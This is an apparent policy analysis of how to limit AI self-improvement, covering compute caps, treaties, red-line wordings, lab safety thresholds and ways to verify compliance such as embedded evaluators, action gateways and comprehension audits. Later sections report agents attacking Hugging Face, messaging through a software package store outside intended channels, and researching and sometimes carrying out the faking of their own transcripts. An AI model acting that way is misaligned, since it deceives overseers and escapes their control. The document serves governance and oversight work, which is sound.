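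A cap takes effect at once and applies whether people or AI systems do the research. But it limits only the quantity of research, so a lab could use its whole allowance on an unsupervised closed loop. The cap would slow that loop but would not make it easier to correct.

A percentage also becomes less restrictive as the lab grows. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a cap cuts research from 50 percent of a lab's compute to 10 percent, and the lab's total compute doubles every year. The amount available for research falls immediately to a fifth of what it was. It returns to its old level once the total has grown fivefold:

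$$t = \log_2 \frac{50}{10} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$$

Growth at the same rate would offset Dean and Larsen's smaller cut, from 66 to 20 percent, in about 1.7 years. The cap would still restrict research after that, since the lab would have several times more research compute without it. But to keep research compute at the lower level, a regulator would have to reduce the percentage every year or limit the absolute amount.

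Labs could also exploit the way the regulator counts compute. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company with several kinds of chip could pick the method and the allocation of chips that made its research share look smallest. It could generate training data before the cap began, or buy data that another company had generated with AI. It could also train on its customers' conversations, turning customer compute into research compute. The AI Futures Project would forbid both buying AI-generated data and training on customers' conversations.

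"Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags" (2026), by elifland and romeo, rates a cap combined with a waiting period as the best option, and a cap alone as similar to or slightly better than a waiting period alone. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, when models are capable enough that a few months' difference between them matters a great deal. The post also considers a "freeze", which would bar any model above a fixed level of ability from doing AI research, however old it is. This would stop the lab's research tools from improving, whereas a waiting period only delays the improvement.

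### Stopping the development of stronger models

A pause on development can leave some research running. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one version in which a lab stops only its frontier training runs, and another in which it also stops small-scale research on capabilities. Under the first version, researchers could keep finding better methods on small models and apply them to a large one as soon as the pause ended.

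The most detailed plan for a longer halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. In the full draft, first published in November 2025, each country promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent others within its borders from doing so. The promise also covers activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows how much further progress would be too much.

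Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they limit the amount of computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval needed |
| From $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Allowed with approval from US and Chinese inspectors, using approved techniques only |
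| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low enough that the draft would ban a new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025 that took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Any other run that exceeded the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said it was for.

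The draft would also require any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. With 16 H100s, a developer could reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach $10^{24}$. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore train modest models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

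People could keep running existing models on monitored chips. The treaty would restrict research on ways to make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that could escape monitoring by spreading the work across many sites, and on better AI chips. Its technical body would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. For banned topics, the prohibition would extend to funding, teaching and publishing. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and keep track of where they work.

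The agreement would stop self-improvement by prohibiting new training methods and stronger models, whether a person or an AI system had developed them, so nobody would have to decide how much of the research was automated.

Without the restrictions on research, the limits on training would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. The transformer alone, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. If progress continued, people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary home computers, which no government could monitor without intruding on everyone.

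Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping early. Once an AI system can do much of the work of AI research, limiting training is no longer enough, because people could use the existing system to discover more efficient methods. Inspectors would then have to check what models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. They note in the draft that, as of August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem capable of advancing superintelligence very far this way.

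That assumption has since become much weaker, because agents now do a substantial share of the research at leading labs. A treaty that let everyone keep running today's models would leave a large automated research workforce in place. The draft would forbid these agents to do the restricted research, but inspectors would have to tell that research apart from ordinary programming. That is harder than detecting large training runs, which the original plan mostly relied on.

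A government could try to evade the agreement by using hidden chips or a new approach to AI that needed few chips. It could also withdraw openly and restart development with the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their chips to slow such a restart, but decided that the benefits of running existing models were worth the risk.

### Pacing or halting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that it would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He expects AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely,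 and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice benefits, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's lead. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses, since governments impose strict safety rules on nuclear power for far smaller risks. They also agree with Amodei that stopping in one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their treaty starts with both countries.

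Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent still has to ask how much of it a halt would remove and whether a milder limit would remove nearly as much. Amodei believes careful development can make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe, even with AI's help. He thinks learning how would take many years of slower development, and that the United States' lead over China is too short to allow this without an international deal. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

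The restrictions on research are harder to defend than those on training. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and admit that the restrictions might have to be broad within AI. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them work on methods that could help both a medical system and a general-purpose one. The draft permits research on particular applications, so officials would have to decide which methods were general enough to restrict. A scientist could also accidentally discover something forbidden, and the draft calls for governments to set up secure ways to report and contain such discoveries.

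The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that could have decided the question. Nuclear research also has fewer everyday uses than research on how to train AI efficiently.

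Governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That risk is a good reason for some public control over AI, but it does not show that research must be banned.

Fist and Khan would restrict only the automated research that posed severe risks, with thresholds based on careful analysis. The researchers and computers would move to safety work and to applying AI in other fields, so innovation overall need not slow down. This would be far less disruptive than a halt if someone could identify the dangerous research in advance. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can, so they set their limits low.

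The main complaint about partial limits is that they only postpone the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. On the same assumptions, 60-day waits would delay it by just under a year. Gould and Bostock estimate delays less than half as long because their model allows research to continue.

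A delay can still help if people use the time well. A few extra months could let a lab find a flaw before it spread to the next model, or give governments time to agree on a stronger limit. The AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI systems could help with safety research. A percentage cap gains most of its time earlier, when models are weaker. People who consider those later systems too dangerous to build would rather gain the time now.

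A halt would also be temporary. Scher and colleagues would lift theirs once conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. A waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if nobody knows by then whether the model is safe. A lab could combine the two by keeping a model out of research until it had passed agreed tests, with a minimum wait so that nobody rushed the tests.

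The AI Futures Project warns that an international slowdown could leave a large stock of computing power that nobody was using to improve AI. If the agreement broke down, developers could turn all of it to research at once, and progress might be faster than if they had never stopped. Slowing development without halting it would leave less unused computing power, but also less time to prepare.

Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively today, but all favour trying moderate limits immediately, so that governments and labs learn how to run stricter ones. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between countries. A short wait or a loose cap could therefore be useful practice for a halt, as long as nobody mistakes it for enough protection.

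## Can the forbidden act be defined precisely enough?

Any limit short of a complete halt needs a definition that separates forbidden research from permitted work. Scientists and campaigners have published several proposed definitions since 2017, and the leading AI companies have written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies.

### Published wordings since 2017

In January 2017, AI researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The twenty-second requires developers to apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number. It doesn't prohibit such systems, so a lab could run a closed loop and still comply if its controls were strict enough. The principle leaves open who would judge that. "Designed to" is also a narrow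 test, because a modern lab's loop is made of many tools that people built for other reasons, such as writing code faster.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went further in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers AI systems creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Otherwise, a lab could argue that a model training its successor was not improving itself.

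This bans what a system could do, even if it has never done it. The words "and assistance" mean that people have to take part in the work as well as agree to it. The scientists would also require developers to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems would not violate the ban. Read literally, though, the ban covers some harmless practices. An agent that splits a job among several instances of the same model is arguably copying itself, and nobody approves each instance.

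The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. One of its example red lines would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", though the campaign does not endorse any particular red line.

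The campaign credits this example to the same Chinese and American scientists, but the wording is weaker than theirs. "Significantly" exempts small improvements, which makes the rule more practical, but someone has to decide what counts as significant. The wording also drops the requirement for human assistance, so a person's signature could be enough to permit an improvement.

The campaign also classes self-improvement as a behaviour of AI systems rather than a use people make of them. The World Economic Forum (2025) draws the same distinction. Classing self-improvement as a behaviour suits a rogue program that copies itself across the internet better than it suits a lab, where agents do AI research because staff tell them to. A rule aimed at labs would have to restrict what companies do with their systems as well as how the systems behave.

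The organisers hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments by the end of 2026. Their account of progress, which runs to about the middle of that year, lists six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty, but no draft that governments were negotiating. Loss of control came up at every workshop. It is also one of the seven areas in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), where the specific red lines had notable support but not full consensus. Participants agreed more easily on the dangers than on the wording of a ban.

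### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the fullest evidence on how AI researchers view such a rule. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through published papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and other participants' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

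Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. People at the labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models with this ability, half expected labs to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

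Opinions on red lines were split, and even supporters saw problems, including how to specify the line. A forecaster at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. For example, a rule could forbid using any model that scores above 80 percent on a particular test of AI research. Anyone could check the score, but a lab's model might exceed it without accelerating research, or stay below it and be dangerous in ways the test missed. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would address the danger directly, but nobody knows how to measure autonomous self-improvement.

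Participants also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a frontier lab called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was the remaining problem, because drawing the line too early would block useful work, while drawing it too late would be useless. One participant thought AI might cross a threshold that sounds alarming today with little consequence.

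Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, the company downgraded the trigger to a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research a lab has automated, to rigid thresholds. Field and colleagues say almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but someone can want both reports and a ban. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" when crossed, whereas in the *Global Call* it is an outright prohibition, so some participants who doubted one kind of red line might accept the other.

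The study is better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Only 14 percent of those invited took part, many came through personal networks, and one person devised the categories for sorting the answers. The interviews also took place before labs automated much of their research in 2026.

### Five test cases

The researcher who worried about enforcement also pointed out that even a compiler, the program that turns code people write into instructions for a chip, might count as self-improvement. Suppose an AI system makes the compiler's output run 5 percent faster. The lab's next training run would then cost less, and so would running the AI system itself. The Asilomar principle would not apply, because nobody designed the system to improve itself. The *Global Call*'s example would probably exempt a gain this small. The IDAIS wording would allow the work if a person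 had approved it and helped.

A blanket exemption for optimising software would be a large loophole, because the same kind of work can save a lab a little electricity or multiply what it can do with its chips. Winsome Marketing reports that Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026 on an optimisation task Anthropic sets each new model, while a skilled person achieves about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours.

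In the second case, an AI system writes most of a lab's code and people review it, as Fortune (2026) describes at Anthropic. All three wordings allow this if the review is real. But the lab can move from here to a closed loop by reviewing less carefully, without changing its written rules.

The third case is an AI system that generates training data, which affects the next model more directly than most code does. A person can approve the dataset without reading much of it. Suppose the system writes a million examples, 100 of which teach a bad habit. Someone who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 100. None of the wordings specifies whether a person must approve each example, a sample or only the plan to generate them.

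The fourth case is an agent that runs experiments overnight. A researcher sets a goal in the evening, and the agent tries a change to the training method every ten minutes, keeping the ones that raise the score. After twelve hours it has run 72 experiments. If it kept one in nine, the method now includes eight changes that nobody has seen, most of them tested on top of earlier ones. The researcher authorised the search in advance, which may satisfy the *Global Call*'s example. Nobody assisted during the night, so the IDAIS statement, read strictly, would forbid the run. If the agent only reports its findings and a person decides which changes to adopt, the objection is much weaker.

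In the last case, an AI system designs and trains its successor without human involvement until a person signs a form at the end. The *Global Call*'s example would allow this if the signature counted as explicit authorisation, and the Asilomar principle would allow it under strict controls. Only the IDAIS wording clearly rules it out, because it requires human assistance and signing a form is not assistance.

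Anthropic has tried to restrict AI research as a category of work. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards related to "frontier LLM development" (work on the most capable language models). It was worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. It limited the model covertly, and researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June that the company had backed down. A user who gets a poor answer under a hidden limit cannot tell whether the request was forbidden or the model failed, and people can uphold a norm only if they can tell what it forbids.

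### When human approval becomes a formality

A signature at the end comes too late to prevent the forbidden act, because the AI system has already designed and trained its successor. The person can only decide whether to use it, and refusing would waste the whole training run. If a person had to approve the design before training began, refusing would waste much less.

Approval also takes time. The volume of code from a typical Anthropic engineer has grown about eightfold since 2024, so if reviewing it took an hour a day then, the same care would take a full working day now. A lab can hire more reviewers, give each change less attention or hand the review to an AI system. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that once AI could run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people by any means.

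The reviewer may also depend on the system for evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that highly automated research could leave AI systems doing much of the analysis behind a safety assessment. People would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated that evidence. Labs already use AI this way to some extent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of whether its models might work against it.

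For approval to count, the person giving it would need enough time, the authority to refuse, and some evidence that did not come from the system itself. They would also have to understand what they were approving, which outsiders could test by questioning the lab's staff. A rule that specified these conditions would be longer than any of the published wordings, but much harder to satisfy with a perfunctory approval.

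### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have had to be more specific, because their safety policies tie particular actions to particular capability levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. The current version dates from April 2025, and in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. Anthropic adopted version 3.4 of its policy in July 2026 and still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind revised its similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025.

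| Policy | Threshold for AI research | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and no deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
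| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Better security and monitoring, and risk reports with outside review; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI at similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use |

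OpenAI's Critical threshold comes with the clearest promise to stop development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that would let development resume. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators, while several organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

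How a company handles doubt matters as much as the threshold itself. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out that a new model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Under a "cannot rule out" test, uncertainty is a reason to act. Anthropic considers its threshold for AI research crossed only if the company determines that it has been, so an unclear result counts as not crossing it.

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. It now commits to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also commits to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or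 soon will, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither commitment would apply if several labs were close in capability and some were careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Capability, human involvement or speed

One advantage of a capability threshold is that a lab can, in principle, test a model before using it, but the tests have not kept up with the models. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy by then, so the conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

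Anthropic has since replaced that threshold with a much higher one. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged the model to be much less capable than the company's human researchers and engineers. That may be correct, but a model could do most of a lab's research long before it could replace everyone.

Measuring the speed of progress avoids having to compare a model with a person. Anthropic's second criterion is whether AI capabilities are advancing at twice the earlier rate. Suppose a lab normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, it would make two years' progress in one, a gain of $9 \times 9 = 81$ times. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, since research also depends on other inputs, such as chips.

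Anthropic acknowledged in its July 2026 changelog that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". It introduced the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in February 2026, and revised it again in April and July. The July revision covers a case in which progress would have slowed without AI but holds steady with it. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, however large AI's contribution, because it sees no reason to expect further acceleration. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but it also means that progress could depend heavily on AI without meeting the speed test.

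The measurements are uncertain too. METR put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.9 in October, just below the threshold of 2. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Analysts using the same evidence could place the lab far below the threshold or well above it.

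That leaves the company a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but the private version added that an overall speed-up of more than double "seems plausible", according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

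Measuring speed also gives a late warning. OpenAI's version requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. The framework's example is a new generation every four weeks, so three or four generations could pass before the company confirmed that it had crossed the threshold. Burtsev's model also implies that a lab could speed up by buying more chips, without any self-improvement, and that a small closed loop could run slowly with nobody in charge.

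A definition based on human involvement is closer to what people fear about loss of control, and a lab can observe that involvement without forecasting what a model will do. But that definition alone would also prohibit harmless closed loops, such as a student's program that tunes a tiny model overnight. A rule could therefore apply only above a certain level of capability or computing power, and treat a sudden increase in the speed of improvement as a reason to investigate.

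Such a rule might require a person to understand and approve each significant change to a frontier model's training before the training run starts. It would allow the compiler and the reviewed code. It would also allow the overnight agent if its changes waited for someone to examine them in the morning, but it would prohibit the successor that a person only signs off on at the end. Training data would remain a problem because nobody can read a million examples, so the rule would have to specify how many a person must read.

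## How could outsiders tell whether a lab was keeping to the limit?

Anyone can find out whether a company has released a model, because customers start using it, but a limit on self-improvement applies to work inside the company. Most of that work looks like ordinary programming. An agent that edits a training script could be fixing a bug, improving the next model, or both. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe self-improvement inside the leading labs only through what the labs publish.

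Sometimes even the lab doesn't know what its AI systems are doing. OpenAI was unaware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Labs may also take fewer precautions with models that only their own staff use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

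### Evaluators inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. Amodei wants every frontier company to host a team of them. The team would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. If the lab had promised a waiting period, an evaluator could look up which models its researchers had used that week. If it had promised that a person would approve each change to the training method, the evaluator could ask that person what they had read before approving it.

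Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require those rivals to do the same. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the state and can demand records without the bank's consent, while an evaluator admitted under a voluntary commitment has only the access the lab grants. Supervisors can fail even with legal powers. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank.

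Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a lab that pays them or controls their access. There are few leading labs to work for, and few organisations have the expertise to evaluate them. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be compulsory audits in which the lab could not choose its auditor.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, with only six days on site (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park while the park refused to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs.

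METR's own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms both limits, though it is much more favourable to OpenAI. It describes three visits between 29 July and 16 August by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. It invited the investigators back after they questioned in their first report how it had put the data together, and again after they noted in their second that the data was incomplete. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have had a narrower set of transcripts and known less about what was missing.

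OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the company's plans to prevent a recurrence, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is the most important omission for a limit on self-improvement. OpenAI published its own account of the wider events, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers that helped validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

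Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

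METR also knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. METR says this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, although it stands by its findings. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

### Records of computing power

Enforcing a research compute cap requires knowing what each chip was used for. The software that assigns jobs to a lab's chips can record who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. An auditor could then total the chip-hours for categories such as research, safety work and serving customers.

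An auditor could fairly easily verify a lab's total compute from chip purchases and electricity bills, but it would be harder to verify how the lab divides that compute among kinds of work. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A 10 percent cap would allow 7.2 million chip-hours of research on stronger models. If the lab labelled another 3.6 million chip-hours of that research as safety work, it would exceed the cap by half while mislabelling only 5 percent of its compute. Customer invoices would not reveal this, because both kinds of work are internal. The auditor would have to read the code and question the people who ran the jobs.

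Nobody outside the labs has such records today. Kokotajlo could cite only estimates when he told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their compute on AI research and development. He proposed cutting the share to something like 10 percent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, lists training compute among the subjects they are most secretive about.

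AI systems might tamper with the records too. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful faking, all of it on a small scale.

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose a record that the AI agents doing the research cannot write themselves. Every action the agents took would pass through a gateway, conventional software that could block the action and would keep its own log, with a copy outside the company. One monitoring model would check every action, and a second, from a different developer, would check all the non-routine actions and a sample of the routine ones. Any monitor could freeze the work, but only a person on an external panel could restart it.

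Ginns and colleagues tested this design on paper against five imagined incidents, and it stopped three before they took effect. The design assumes that the gateway covers every route by which an agent can act, but in July, OpenAI's agents communicated through a store of software packages that nobody had intended for messaging.

### Published figures on research speed

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on how much research their AI systems do. In September, OpenAI argued that the public needs to understand how AI systems are "driving research progress, inside of frontier labs", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Kokotajlo says that if the labs truly slowed down, the trend towards automated research would visibly bend downwards.

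A small slowdown would be hard to detect because METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up is very uncertain, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A fall from twice the old rate to one and a half times might not show up in the next estimate. Even a real fall would not prove that the lab was obeying a limit, since it could have another cause, such as a shortage of chips. Britain's AI Security Institute also warned on 30 November, in its *Technical primer*, that measurement may fall further behind as progress speeds up.

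The companies choose what to measure, and they can stop publishing their figures. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has named a value that would trigger a limit. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described the evidence on automated AI research as patchy and dependent on voluntary disclosure, and noted that existing transparency laws did not target this kind of work.

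Disclosure has not improved across the industry. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index had added questions and companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, which may explain some of the fall. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described an October report on the companies' efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look" at that work.

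### Staff who report violations

Employees know things that these figures would not show. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, for example, has said publicly that he can "barely look at raw code anymore" and struggles to engage with the models' explanations of their work. A lab's review statistics could look satisfactory even if its staff worked this way.

Employees can face repercussions for speaking out. Kokotajlo says he resigned from OpenAI partly so that he could talk more freely. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that OpenAI was the only lab to have published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026, and that it did so after media pressure. It also reports that a California law, SB 53, introduces whistleblower protections in 2026.

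Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report danger or lawbreaking. An employee who reveals that a lab has broken a voluntary limit may be reporting neither, so a norm would need its own protected channel to an outside body. Employees can also report only what they notice, and if agents do most of the research overnight and other agents summarise it in the morning, employees may never see a violation.

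### Audits of what staff understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test people's understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The piece of research might be a new dataset or a change to the training method, and it counts as one contribution even if hundreds of agents worked on it. The audit has six stages:

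1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with expert-level technical knowledge learn the lab's methods and get access to its code and documents. They rotate so that new people periodically examine each team.
2. **Monitoring.** The auditors follow code changes, experiments, the allocation of research compute and decisions to start large training runs. They also look for signs of inattention, such as a fall in the time people spend inspecting agents' work.
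3. **Selection.** They choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because they are important or show warning signs.
4. **The audit itself.** The auditors study the contribution before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain how the work was designed, what it does, how it can fail and why it changed. People may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to produce answers. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
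5. **Response.** The team can correct the draft report and appeal to a review board. After a failure, the lab has to pause the release or internal use of any system that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases.
6. **Wider review.** The board looks for trends across teams and checks the auditors' own work, and the lab updates its procedures.

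For each important aspect of the work, at least one person on the team has to give an adequate answer, based on what they knew when they approved it. The standard is strictest for design, code and process. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. A researcher who adopted eight changes from an agent's overnight run without examining them would probably fail.

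The number of random audits a lab needs depends on how common failures are. If a fraction $f$ of contributions would fail, the number of audits that gives a probability $p$ of finding at least one failure is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

rounded up. This assumes that failures are independent of one another.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
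|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
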